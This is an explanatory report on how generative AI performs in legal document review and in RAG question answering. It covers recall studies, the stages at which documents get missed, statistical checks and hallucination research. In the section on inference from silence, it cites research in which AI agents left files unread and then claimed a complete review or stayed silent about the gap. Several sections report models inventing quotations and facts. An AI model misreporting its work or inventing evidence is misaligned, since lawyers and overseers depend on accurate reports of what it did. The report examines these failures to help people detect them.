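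Their better evidence comes from a classifier they trained on just 2,000 of the contract reviewers' decisions, using a method they call S-CAL. They excluded the expert's 1,000 documents from the training data and repeated the process 20 times. On average, S-CAL did about as well as aiR at both of aiR's usable settings: a liberal one, which includes borderline documents and produced the 88 percent, and a strict one, which excludes them. S-CAL also ranks every document, so lawyers can choose how far down the list to review and see what another thousand documents would add. Converting the documents into vectors took less than an hour, and S-CAL then ran in eight seconds on an ordinary computer.

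Surprisingly, S-CAL agreed with the expert more closely than its human trainers did, with an overlap of 0.361 versus 0.322. Cormack and Grossman had seen the same effect in earlier work. This is probably because a classifier learns the general pattern in its examples, so scattered mistakes partly cancel out.

S-CAL needs little computing, but on this collection it takes more human time than aiR. At the managed team's pace, coding 2,000 documents takes 50 to 65 hours, although contract reviewers do that work and a more senior lawyer may have to write aiR's prompt. Neither method would need more human time on a much larger collection, because the prompt and the training set stay the same, while reviewers in a managed review would have to read far more documents. Cormack and Grossman could not compare running costs because Relativity declined to tell them how much use a subscription includes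 or what it charges beyond that.

They list several other limits. The study covers one matter, one team of reviewers and one attempt at writing prompts, which Redgrave has kept confidential. The 45,004 documents are a small, non-random part of a collection of 1.4 million. The opioid lawsuits also received enormous press coverage, so results from them may not carry over to an obscure dispute, particularly for a language model, which may have learned background from that coverage in training. Cormack and Grossman also have an interest in the results, since they developed the methods that did well in their reanalysis. They ran those methods on decisions that the reviewers had already made.

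### What the shared data decide

Both sides accept the same numbers and mostly differ over what to compare. Keeling compares two complete processes as a client might buy them. His case is strong on that comparison because managed review with active learning is a standard service that courts accept, and this one missed a third of what the expert considered responsive. Even if the software ranked the documents well, a client who paid for the 1,123 hours would still have received that result. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, adds that the Redgrave team counted close calls against the AI.

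Cormack and Grossman ask whether generative AI explains the difference, and the data do not show that it does. The managed review missed relevant documents because its human reviewers rejected them, and a conventional classifier performed about as well as aiR when nobody filtered its selections. Their reanalysis is therefore a good reason not to cite the 88 and 64 percent figures as proof that language models search better than older software. The title of a Redgrave article, *Better Than TAR. Nearly Expert*, encourages that interpretation. Cameron thinks "better at TAR" would have been accurate, since aiR beat one particular active-learning review at its own task.

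The overlap figures do not fully support either side. At the liberal setting used for the headline result, aiR's overlap with the expert was 0.275, lower than the contract reviewers' 0.322, because it selected so many documents that he rejected. At the strict setting, its overlap was 0.421, the highest of any method in the comparison. This may be the best evidence in the data that aiR applied the legal test well, and it appears in the critics' own paper. But the figures are based on only 73 responsive documents, so part of the difference could be chance. The lawyer who wrote the prompt may also have understood the request the same way the expert did, and with only one prompt writer and one expert, the study cannot rule this out.

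The filtered comparison also has a weakness, because the contract reviewers coded the documents without seeing aiR's reasons for selecting them. Reviewers who could read those reasons might have accepted more of the documents, so 59.5 percent may be too low for aiR followed by a human check. Nobody has measured how much difference this would make, or whether the additional documents would really be responsive.

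The two sides also disagree about precision. Keeling attributes the low figures partly to the collection's richness of 7.3 percent, well below the 20 to 25 percent that the study had aimed for. Cormack and Grossman reply that they find no evidence for this, and that if it were true, the tools would do worse still on the full collection, assuming its richness is lower. Simple arithmetic supports both the explanation and the warning:

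precision = recall × richness ÷ (recall × richness + false-positive rate × (1 − richness))

aiR's false-positive rate, the share of non-responsive documents it wrongly selected, was about 17 percent. If that rate and the recall stayed the same, precision would rise to between 56 and 63 percent at the richness Redgrave had planned for, and fall to 9 percent at a richness of 2 percent. However, precision can be high even when richness is low. Cormack and Grossman point to the 2009 evaluation of legal search, where tasks with a richness of 1.5 percent or less still produced precision between 67 and 88 percent, so the methods must have wrongly selected a far smaller share of the non-responsive documents than aiR did.

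This evidence gives a producing party little reason to expect higher recall from aiR than from active learning if it plans to have contract reviewers approve every document. If it plans to rely on the software's labels, it can choose between aiR and a small, well-trained classifier based on price, how much of its senior lawyers' time each requires, and whether it needs a finely adjustable cutoff.

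### The expert who changed his mind

After finishing his blind review, the Redgrave expert looked again at 151 documents that he had marked non-responsive and aiR had marked responsive. This time he could see aiR's reasons and the passages it cited. He changed 10 of the documents to responsive and, according to Cameron, moved another six to borderline.

Keeling presents this as a benefit. The expert kept his original answer in most cases, so he was not simply deferring to the software, and he decided on reflection that about one document in 15 was something the other side had asked for. For a lawyer looking for evidence, finding those documents is well worth an hour or two of rereading.

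Cameron, however, argues that if the 10 changes were corrections, the expert had missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12 percent, so his recall was about the same as the tool's 88 percent. If they were not corrections, fluent explanations had persuaded an expert to give wrong answers. It is unclear which happened because no second expert reviewed the changes. Cameron connects the result with automation bias, the tendency to check something less carefully the more polished it looks.

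The second look was also one-sided because the expert did not revisit documents that he had called responsive and aiR had rejected. His changes therefore could not lower aiR's score. Counting the 10 new decisions raises aiR's recall from 88 to 89 percent and its precision from 29 to 33 percent. The managed review's recall would be between 57 and 69 percent, depending on how many of the 10 documents its reviewers had also accepted. The published comparison avoids this problem by using the blind decisions.

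The data do not fully support Cameron's claim that the study observed automation bias, because people also change their minds without help. If the expert had been as consistent as the state archivist and had again marked 73 documents on a second reading, between 8 and 18 of them would not have been marked the first time. The comparison is rough, since the archivist was judging different records. Still, 10 changes among 151 disputed documents is about what a second reading alone might produce. To measure the effect of the explanations, Redgrave would have needed a control group of disputed documents that the expert reread without explanations. Cameron proposes running the test in both directions and having an independent expert rule on every change.

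Until somebody does this, it is safer to use AI explanations to find documents than to help judge how well the AI performed. To validate a review, Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a second pass in which readers revisit their disagreements with the original decisions. That pass carries the same risk when an AI tool made those decisions and the readers can see its explanations.

### The Florida study

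Keeling also led a smaller study of the same product, published in the *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026), a special issue of the University of Florida's Journal of Technology Law & Policy. The documents came from a closed matter in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. The researchers first removed about 6 percent of the documents because the extracted text was missing, too short or too long for aiR. From the rest, they drew 1,600 emails, attachments and similar files, spread across custodians and document types.

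The prompt was based on the original reviewers' instructions and adjusted after trials on two sets of 50 documents. The original reviewers made some of the early mistakes. In the first set, they and aiR disagreed on six documents, and the lawyers who settled the conflicts sided with aiR on five. In the second set, the lawyers sided with aiR on four of ten. Most changes to the prompt told aiR not to treat certain industry terms as proof of responsiveness.

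On the 1,600 documents, aiR sorted its answers as follows.

| aiR's answer | Documents | Responsive by the reference judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not responsive | 600 | 10 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Error | 16 | 9 |
| Total | 1,600 | 559 |

If only documents in the first row count as found, recall is 83.9 percent and precision is 84.7 percent. Including the borderline documents raises recall to 96.2 percent and lowers precision to 58.4 percent. A draft of *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, gave the recall as 89 percent, and that superseded figure may still be in circulation.

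Two attorneys who had led the original review made the reference judgments. They divided the 1,600 documents between them and wrote down their reasons, with instructions not to defer to aiR or to the earlier coding. This was more careful than reusing the old decisions, but the same attorneys had settled the conflicts during the trials, so the researchers had tuned the prompt to the attorneys' understanding of the request. Only one attorney judged each document, so the study does not show how often the two would have disagreed. The article says that aiR performed on par with the attorney reviewers and made fewer false positives, but its results table gives scores only for aiR.

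aiR's precision of 84.7 percent would be much lower in a typical collection, where a smaller share of the documents is responsive. More than a third of the sample was responsive, compared with 7.3 percent of the Redgrave documents. aiR wrongly selected about 8 percent of the non-responsive documents. At the same error rates, its precision would be about 45 percent if 7.3 percent of the documents were responsive, and about 17 percent if 2 percent were.

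The researchers reported that aiR did poorly when sorting documents by some issues. One issue covered only the year 2023. aiR found every document on it, but 76 of the 93 it selected were wrong, largely because it had no access to the documents' dates. A date filter would have solved this problem. aiR also did poorly on an issue whose evidence was mostly in spreadsheets and charts. The researchers gave up on issue coding for a set of industry workpapers after trying a sample. The software had stored each workpaper's explanatory cover page as a separate document, and the extracted text did not show which boxes on a checklist someone had ticked. The researchers suggest merging each cover page with its workpaper.

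### No equivalent test of question-answering tools

All of these studies tested per-document review. No vendor or researcher appears to have published a recall figure for a RAG question-answering tool scored against lawyers' judgments on a litigation collection. The tests on the Enron and Jeb Bush emails do not provide one, since the first used machine-written questions with one correct email each and the second produced no recall figures. Cameron notes that the Redgrave study tested no summaries, chronologies or case narratives, and writes that lawyers use such outputs every day without a comparable study to support them.

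*From Process to Evidence* (2026) offers a reason for the lack of such tests. Like Relativity, it ties recall to decisions about a fixed set of documents. It adds that statistical methods do not apply to a generated text because the text is "a particular writing, not a sample from a space of writings". That is fair for a single answer but too broad for a RAG tool as a whole, because the tool picks its passages from a fixed collection and a researcher can count how many responsive documents it picks.

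The Redgrave documents would suit such a test because each already has a reviewer's label and 1,000 also have an expert's. A single broad question would produce very low recall. The collection holds about 3,300 responsive documents by the expert's standard, so a tool that reads 50 documents could not exceed about 1.5 percent. It would be more informative to ask several hundred narrow questions and record how often the model received at least one document containing the answer.

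Users of RAG can learn something from the existing tests about the step after retrieval. On the Redgrave documents, a language model given a document applied a difficult legal standard about as well as a contract reviewer did. However, aiR read all 45,004 documents, while a RAG tool would have excluded nearly all of them before its language model judged any.

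## Missed documents

In a per-document review, a miss is a responsive document labeled non-responsive. A question-answering tool doesn't label documents, so its answer misses a document if it includes nothing from that document, even though the document would have changed the answer or added something the lawyer needed. What counts as a miss depends on the purpose of the search, because a lawyer preparing to question a witness doesn't need every document that a producing party must give its opponent.

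A document can drop out at five points between the company's files and the written answer.

| Stage | How the document drops out | Where a lawyer can look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Nobody collected it, or a keyword filter removed it | The list of custodians and the filter terms |
| Indexing | The platform stores it, but the tool's index lacks some or all of its text | Index counts and error lists |
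| Retrieval | The search ranks it too low | The list of retrieved documents |
| Reading | The search retrieves it, but the reading limit keeps it from the model | The documents retrieved but not analyzed |
| Writing | The model reads it but leaves it out of the answer | The documents read but not cited |

The way to recover a missed document depends on the stage at which it was lost. A better question can retrieve a document that ranked too low, but a file missing from the index must be added before any question can find it. Under Everlaw's published limits for Deep Dive, up to 150 documents per question can be lost at the reading stage alone.

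### Files that never enter the index

Relativity's Assist works only from extracted text, so it leaves out a scanned letter until someone runs optical character recognition on it. Relativity also warns that, depending on the processing settings, the text extracted from a spreadsheet may lack formulas, embedded objects or data from multiple tabs. This is harder to notice than a missing file, because the spreadsheet is in the index and may appear in answers even if, for example, a list of failed tests on its second tab was not extracted.

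Assist silently skips any file with more than 5 MB of extracted text, which is roughly 800,000 words of English. Few letters or contracts come close to that limit, but exported chat histories and large spreadsheets can exceed it. According to Relativity's *Working with indexes*, when a build finishes without errors, a check mark appears with a confirmation that the index includes all documents. Skipped files don't count as errors, so the check mark is poor evidence that the index is complete. It is safer to list the oversized files separately and have someone read them.

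Other companies do count the documents they leave out of the index. Lighthouse's *Indexing Tab* describes a column for files left out because of their size, and Nuix's *Work with index status* describes a page that shows how many documents failed indexing, were excluded or are still waiting.

A user's permissions can cause relevant documents to be missed. Assist answers only from documents the user has permission to open, so an associate without access to the board minutes might be told that nothing was found, while a partner gets three citations. Relativity warns that two people may receive different answers to the same question. Everlaw avoids the problem by barring users with restricted access from Deep Dive.

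An index can also be out of date. Assist builds its index from a saved search, and someone has to rebuild the index when documents are added to that search. Deep Dive adds new uploads automatically and displays a warning while it processes them, but only in projects the firm has enrolled. Enrollment costs credits, so some teams enroll only part of a database. Everlaw advises these teams to track the documents they leave out and make sure people review them.

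### Read but left out of the answer

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues measured how often a model leaves out something it has read. They planted defects in five sets of files, including a software team's backlog, a collection of mathematical proofs and a billing service's code, and asked agents built on 12 recent models to review them. When a model had received every line needed to identify a defect, the final report mentioned the defect 83.2 percent of the time. When it had received only some or none of those lines, the figure was 1.8 percent.

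The model therefore failed to report about one in six planted defects after reading the evidence for them. In some of these cases it didn't recognize the defect, because the evidence was often spread over several files. A plainly worded email should be easier to recognize, but many emails matter in a lawsuit only because of what another document says.

Length alone no longer explains much of this loss in the strongest models. In one OpenAI test, a model has to reproduce its reply to one of eight nearly identical requests in a long conversation. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 percent on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 percent on conversations of up to a million. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5 and 73.8 percent. A RAG tool might read only about 25,000 tokens for one question. But the question in OpenAI's test identifies the passage to reproduce, while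 a model answering a lawyer must decide which of the 50 documents are worth mentioning.

The content surrounding a passage can matter more than its length. A language model gives each part of its input a share of what engineers call attention, and the shares add up to 1. If the right passage has the score *s* and the other passages have scores *s₁*, *s₂* and so on, its share is

eˢ ÷ (eˢ + eˢ¹ + eˢ² + …)

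*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) illustrates this with an example in which the passage containing the answer scores 9, a passage on the same subject without the answer scores 8, and irrelevant text scores 1. Among 100 irrelevant passages, the passage with the answer receives 97 percent of the attention. The first few related passages cause most of the loss. Its share falls to 21 percent if ten of the 100 are on the same subject, and to 3 percent if all of them are.

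Experiments with three open models at 128,000 tokens showed the same pattern. In one of them, 58 percent of the total loss in accuracy came from making the first tenth of the surrounding passages related to the question. A RAG tool selects passages because they are related to the question, so its model usually receives many such passages at once.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested how well small open models recall a line such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" when other text surrounds it. With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text, one model was right at least 96 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent when lines of the same form replaced the neutral text, some giving the river a different code. Part of this fall is unavoidable, because a text with two codes for the same river has no single right answer. Lawyers face the same problem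 when a contract exists in four drafts with different prices. A useful answer would report all four prices, but a model may report only one.

A passage's position in a long text can also affect how well a model uses it. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' performance on a math problem placed at the end or in the middle of a long text. When worked solutions to other problems surrounded it, three of four newer models did about equally well in both positions. When unanswered problems surrounded it, all four scored 16 to 56 percentage points lower in the middle than at the end. Each condition had only 50 problems. The test also placed the task itself inside the long text, whereas a RAG tool can keep the lawyer's question separate from the evidence, so the losses in discovery are probably smaller.

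### Near-duplicates and reworded questions

Company files contain many copies of the same text, since every reply may quote the earlier messages and every draft repeats most of the last one. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes how an ordinary search then returns several copies of one passage. For example, 50 documents given to a model might include only five different emails, with ten copies of each.

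In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) gave small language models up to five documents that all contained the answer to a question. Copies or paraphrases of one document did not significantly improve the answers, but documents of different kinds, such as a news report and a blog post, improved correctness by 17 to 47 percent. Everlaw says that its processing limits repeated chunks, including near-duplicate documents. This leaves room in the search results for other evidence, but it may also leave out a contract draft that differs from another only in the clause the lawyer is looking for.

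Similar documents also make retrieval harder. Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, wrote questions that required four separate facts and checked whether a strong embedding model put all the necessary evidence in its top ten results. It did so for 66.4 percent of the questions about Wikipedia, 27.9 percent about patents, 8.5 percent about company filings and 5.0 percent about the US Code. The more similar a collection's passages were on average, the worse the model did. Its results did not follow the share of repeated facts, which was highest in the company filings. With four collections this is only suggestive, but passages that look alike and say different things may be a bigger obstacle than repeated facts.

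The wording of a question affects which documents the system retrieves. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) found that vector search handled superfluous words better than keyword search did, while keyword search was better at handling typing errors. A more formal tone made little difference to either. Relativity recommends adding synonyms and related terms, such as "bribe," "gift" and "incentive." Assist also searches in English unless the user asks for another language, so a question in English may miss Spanish documents. Repeating the same question can also produce a slightly different answer.

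### How the losses multiply

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that the index contains 98 percent of the documents that bear on a narrow question, that 85 percent of those reach the model, and that the model uses 90 percent of what it reads. The answer then reflects

0.98 × 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.75

or three quarters of the relevant documents, although no single stage looks alarming. If a keyword filter had already removed 30 percent of them before indexing, the figure would be 52 percent.

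The calculation also helps a team decide where to focus its effort. A perfect index would raise the result only to 76.5 percent, while getting 95 percent of the indexed documents to the model would raise it to 84 percent. For a broad question, the share of indexed documents that reach the model would be far lower than 85 percent because of the reading limit.

Even when an index is missing few documents overall, it may be missing every document of one type. If the 2 percent missing from the index are the engineers' handwritten test notes, the tool can't find any of them, however well the later stages work.

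### The inference from silence

A lawyer asks whether anyone warned the board about the valve, and the tool finds nothing. The conclusion that no written warning exists depends on a chain of claims:

1. If a written warning existed, the company collected it and no filter removed it.
2. If the collection contained it, the index included its text and the lawyer had permission to see it.
3. If the index included it, the search retrieved it and the model read it.
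4. If the model read it, the answer would mention it.
5. The answer mentions no warning.
6. So no written warning exists.

The tool cannot test the claim about collection, which has nothing to do with AI. It cannot find a warning sent from a director's personal phone if nobody collected the phone. The lawyer can largely verify the claim about the index by comparing document counts, checking for files without text and asking an administrator about permissions.

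In a large collection, the weakest claim is usually that the model read the warning. In the *MExAS* tests, too, failing to read documents was a much bigger problem than misjudging them. Based on Smyth and colleagues' figure of 83 percent, the answer would probably mention the warning if it reached the model, though this is less certain when the warning's meaning depends on other documents.

The lawyer also cannot establish that the search was complete by asking the tool whether it checked everything. In 67.9 percent of the runs that Smyth and colleagues evaluated, the agent left at least one file unread, although all the files would have fit into the model's context window. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. The researchers designed the tasks to bring out this behavior, so the rate in ordinary use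 may be lower. A list of the searches that ran, which Assist displays with its response, is better evidence than the model's description of its work.

Silence still counts for something, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that a warning exists, and *s* the probability that the tool would report it if it did. Assuming that the tool never reports a warning that doesn't exist, the probability that one exists despite the silence is

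p × (1 − s) ÷ (p × (1 − s) + 1 − p)

Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the collection contains a warning, and the tool reports none. If the tool would report three out of four such warnings, the probability falls to 20 percent. If it would report only one in ten, because a single email rarely ranks high enough, the probability falls only to 47 percent. How much a negative answer should lower the lawyer's estimate therefore depends on *s*, the probability that the tool would report a warning that exists. No vendor publishes *s*, and it varies with the question.

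A keyword search with no hits supports a narrower but much firmer conclusion. If a search for "valve" returns nothing, no text in the index contains that word, except where it was misspelled or scanned incorrectly. No ranking or reading limit affects the result, and an opponent who repeats the search will get the same one. The result still depends on what the company collected and indexed. Reveal's *Indexing Errors*, for example, explains how to filter for documents with alerts, including those that failed indexing.

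If a keyword search finds no document containing the word, the lawyer can conclude that no document discusses the valve only by also assuming that everyone who discussed it used that word. The STAIRS study showed how badly this assumption can fail. But the lawyer knows exactly what the assumption is and can test it by searching for other words. When a RAG system finds nothing, by contrast, nobody can say which documents the search has ruled out.

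### Detecting misses on a live matter

The easiest test uses documents the lawyers already know about, such as those mentioned in client interviews or the other side's complaint. For each document, the team writes a question it should answer, preferably without copying its wording. They then check whether the document is in the index, whether the system retrieved it, and whether it appears in the answer. If it is missing, these checks show at which stage it was lost.

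If the answers reflect 45 of 60 known documents, the estimated success rate is 75 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 62 to 85 percent. If they reflect all of 30 known documents, the miss rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, by the rule of three. Both figures are probably too favorable. The lawyers know about these documents because somebody found or remembered them, and obscure emails are harder to find.

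Naming the item to look for also works better than a general request to check for gaps. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had language models check medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. Across eight versions of the check, the models scored a note with a missing fact below the complete version only 50 to 63 percent of the time (guessing would give 50 percent), compared with 79 to 94 percent for notes with added or altered facts. A procedure that first listed the facts in the transcript and then searched the note for each one detected 25 to 37 percent of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 3 to 6 percent. A second model's approval of an answer as complete is therefore weak evidence that the first model didn't leave out relevant documents it had read.

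A random sample coded by hand avoids the bias toward familiar documents. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* points out that measuring recall depends little on the technology used for the review, so the same sample can test any tool. But a narrow question may have only 20 relevant documents in a million, and a sample of 3,000 would contain an average of 0.06 of them.

The team can instead code the sample for the case as a whole. At a richness of 2 percent, a sample of 3,000 documents contains about 60 responsive ones, and the team can use each as the target of a question, as in the test with known documents. Reading the sample takes about 60 hours at the earlier pace. The sample should come from everything the company collected, because a sample from the index would exclude any documents the index left out.

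Comparison with an independent method requires less reading. Suppose that a series of questions to the RAG tool turned up 200 relevant documents, a keyword search turned up 300, and 150 appear on both lists. The tool found 150 of the keyword search's 300, or half. If it also found half of all the relevant documents, there must be 400 in total. This is the capture-recapture method that biologists use to count fish:

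total = documents found by A × documents found by B ÷ documents found by both = 200 × 300 ÷ 150 = 400

The two methods together found 350 different documents, so about 50 remain.

The estimate assumes independence: a relevant document found by one method is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, both methods tend to find the plainly worded documents and miss the coded or scanned ones. If another 200 relevant documents are images without text, neither method can find them and the calculation still gives 400, although the true total is 600 and the tool found a third instead of half. Conversely, if the keyword search finds mainly names and the RAG tool mainly paraphrases, the overlap is small and the estimate is too high.

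Repeated questions provide a similar check within one tool. The team asks the same thing in ten different ways and records how many of the questions brought up each relevant document. An estimator devised by the statistician Anne Chao puts the number still unseen at

f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

where f₁ is the number of documents that came up exactly once and f₂ the number that came up exactly twice. With 40 and 20, the estimate is 40 more documents. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applied such estimates to the decision when to end a review and reported good results in simulations. It needed a special sampling method, because the estimators do not apply directly to ordinary active learning. Ten wordings by the same lawyer are not independent samples either, so the result is best treated as a minimum.

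Splitting the collection finds documents that rewording the question alone cannot. Deep Dive does not consider a document's date or custodian when judging its relevance, but a user can restrict a question to the results of an ordinary search. Asking the same question separately for each of 24 months raises the number of documents the model can read from 50 to 1,200. A lone email from a quiet month is also much more likely to be read, because it is no longer ranked against the hundreds that people wrote after the valve failed.

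## Invented passages

An invented passage is a quotation, fact, event or document reference that appears in a question-answering tool's answer but not in any document in the collection. Lawyers usually call this a hallucination, but they also use that word for several other errors that need a different correction.

### Errors that resemble invention

Take a made-up email that an engineer, Dana Reyes, sent to the plant manager, Mark Olsen:

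Two of the forty valves leaked in Tuesday's pressure test. Priya thinks the seal could fail in cold weather if we stay with the cheaper rubber. The supplier told me it holds down to −30 °C. Can we delay the Denver shipment until we retest?

Olsen never replied, and the supplier's statement was untrue. A lawyer asks what the engineers knew about the seal, and the tool's answer includes these five sentences.

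| Sentence in the answer | Comparison with the collection | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Olsen replied that the shipment could not wait. | The collection contains no reply. | Invented passage |
| Reyes thought the seal could fail in cold weather if the company stayed with the cheaper rubber. | This was Priya's view, which Reyes passed on. | Real passage, wrong person |
| Priya concluded that the seal would fail in cold weather. | She thought it *could* fail, and only with the cheaper rubber. | Paraphrase that changes the strength and drops a condition |
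| Two of forty valves leaked in a pressure test (with a link to the minutes of a budget meeting). | The claim is true, but the minutes don't mention the test. | True claim, wrong citation |
| According to Reyes, the supplier had told her that the rubber held down to −30 °C. | The email supports this sentence, although the supplier was wrong. | Faithful report of a false document |

The tool made no error in the last sentence, which attributes the false claim to the person who wrote it. A lawyer often needs to know exactly what someone wrote in an email, even if it was false. The tool would have made an error if it had dropped the attribution and written that the rubber held down to −30 °C. The second sentence has the same fault as the answer in Ankura's test that attributed George Bush's position to his brother.

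Paraphrase and invention can be hard to separate. "Priya warned the plant manager that the seal would fail" exaggerates a real opinion and adds a conversation that nobody recorded. As a rough test, a sentence is a paraphrase if an editor could correct it by bringing it closer to a passage in the collection. If there is no such passage, the editor has to delete the sentence.

Inventions can also take longer to expose. A lawyer who opens Reyes's email sees at once that "would" should have been "could". But if the sentence about Olsen's reply links to the same email, the lawyer may assume the link is wrong and look for the reply. Like any negative, the absence of a reply is difficult to prove.

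### The closed-collection argument

Some people in the industry argue that invention is mainly a problem of public chatbots. Doug Austin, an e-discovery specialist, argues in eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations are Different for eDiscovery Solutions* (2026) that discovery tools' errors are "typically not fabrications" because the tools work on a defined body of actual evidence. He says the errors are more likely to be misinterpretations, misclassifications or overgeneralizations of real data. The transcription company Rev goes further, telling lawyers that "closed-loop" AI, which may use only the transcripts, exhibits and discovery files they provide, cannot introduce citations, quotes or factual claims from outside them.

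Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The tool searches a defined collection of real evidence.
2. So every passage it gives the language model comes from a real document.
3. The model writes its answer only from those passages.
4. So every claim in the answer comes from a real document.
5. If the model misinterprets a document, the lawyer can follow a link to the evidence, and courts already accept measures of how often such tools err.
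6. So discovery tools may misread evidence, but they do not invent it.

Even when a model is given retrieved passages, it can add a sentence that has no source, because it still composes its answer token by token. A developer could ensure that quotations come from the documents by having ordinary software copy them from the index, but the model would still write the surrounding sentences, which could also lack a source.

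Links help a lawyer catch errors, but a working link proves only that the cited document exists. Austin acknowledges that the AI may misinterpret the evidence, and says people must check the output. The measures he mentions, recall, precision and elusion, were designed for decisions about documents, so Olsen's invented reply, which has no document to classify, is neither a true nor a false positive.

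Legal research companies had already made similar claims about tools that search statutes and court decisions. In 2023 Casetext said that its assistant CoCounsel did not make up facts because it answered only from known, reliable sources. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three other research tools on more than 200 legal questions and reviewed the answers by hand. Their Stanford-led study, *Hallucination-Free?*, counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained incorrect information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

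The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of the questions. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42 percent. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent. Many of the errors counted as hallucinations were not inventions. Lexis+ AI, for instance, applied a real abortion-law standard that the Supreme Court had overruled. But Westlaw's tool, though confined to genuine sources, also cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

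In LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, Damien Charlotin, who maintains a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations, calls the study behind these percentages outdated and considers today's tools much better. But he rejects the claim that they never hallucinate, and shows that most vendors have stopped making it. LexisNexis, for example, changed the title of a 2024 article from "Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations" to "Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations".

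Discovery vendors' own documents also contradict the strong version of the argument. Relativity's *Generative AI considerations in aiR for Case Strategy*, last updated in April 2026, describes a tool that extracts facts from case documents and drafts witness summaries and deposition outlines. Relativity warns that the AI may "make something important up", such as a fact that is not in the document. It also warns that a fact's date may differ from the one in the document, and that a witness summary may mention things that were not in any of the material the model received.

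Relativity says it did not see such hallucinations in rigorous testing, but it doesn't publish the test. Companies also have legal reasons to warn of rare events, so the warning is weak evidence of how often these hallucinations happen. The warning is still notable because the tool extracts facts from one document at a time, which is about as closed as a collection can be.

The same tool could spread an invented fact, because it writes witness summaries and outlines from the extracted facts and document summaries without going back to the documents' full text. If an earlier step invented a fact, the outline could repeat it. The outline would then agree with everything the model had received but still contain something found in no testimony or document.

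### Tests on supplied documents

A direct way to test for invention is to ask about something the documents don't contain. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, did this with 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Roig generated the documents from a database, using templates, and so knew exactly what they contained. Some questions were about people or things that appeared in none of the documents, and others were about details missing from a particular document. A model that gave a specific answer about a nonexistent person had invented the answer.

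The best model fabricated answers to 1.19 percent of these questions when given 32,000 tokens of documents, a little more than the 25,000 that a RAG tool might read for one question. Other leading models tested did so for 5 to 7 percent. With 200,000 tokens, every model that could handle that much text fabricated answers to more than 10 percent.

These rates apply only to questions without an answer, but lawyers ask such questions without knowing it. Anyone who has just read Reyes's email might naturally ask, "What did Olsen reply?" Even if there is no reply, the search will return the closest passages it can find, perhaps Olsen's replies about other shipments, which give the model plausible material for an answer.

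How well a model finds facts in documents is a poor guide to how often it invents facts the documents don't contain. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), an earlier study using the same method, DeepSeek-V3 correctly answered 88.3 percent of questions about single documents when it had 128,000 tokens of text. It also fabricated answers to 30.4 percent of the questions about missing information. A legal team would therefore miss this weakness if it tested a tool only with documents the team already knew about.

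Roig works for an AI company, Kamiwaza AI, and did not test commercial models such as GPT and Claude or the search step of a RAG tool. The 32,000-token results show that models can invent answers even when given the documents, but not how often this happens on any litigation platform.

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, used a document collection closer to a case record. They collected 300 documents on the legal battle over banning TikTok in the United States, including 145 legal documents and 150 news articles. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that retrieves and cites passages, five questions ranging from broad to very specific. They varied the number of documents available to each tool, up to 300 for Gemini and NotebookLM and 100 for ChatGPT.

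Forty percent of the answers from ChatGPT and Gemini contained at least one hallucination, compared with 13 percent (2 of 15) from NotebookLM. With so few answers, NotebookLM's true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 40 percent. One researcher judged all the answers.

Most of the errors were the kind Austin expects. The tools made unsupported statements about a document's purpose or audience, or presented a senator's opinion as established fact. But several included fabricated quotations, and Hagar and colleagues don't say which tool produced them. They tested the tools for journalism in the summer of 2025 and did not use a litigation platform.

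### The Luxembourg study

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli of the University of Luxembourg measured legal RAG systems in more detail in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (August 2026). They compared eight systems on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, in English, and on Luxembourg's civil code, in French.

Each system combined one of two search methods, BM25 keyword ranking or the embedding model E5, with one of four language models. The search passed the ten highest-ranked chunks, about 6,000 tokens in total, to the language model. GPT-4 generated the 317 questions and their reference answers, and a legal expert reviewed them.

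Software split each answer into claims, the smallest statements that someone can check on their own. The researchers define two rates:

claim-level rate = hallucinated claims ÷ all claims

answer-level rate = answers with at least one hallucinated claim ÷ all answers

The same team's *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026), which supplied the data, counts a claim as hallucinated if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved chunk supports it. This definition is closer to invention than the Stanford one, but it could also include claims supported by a chunk that the search missed.

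| System | GDPR: claims | GDPR: answers | Civil code: claims | Civil code: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
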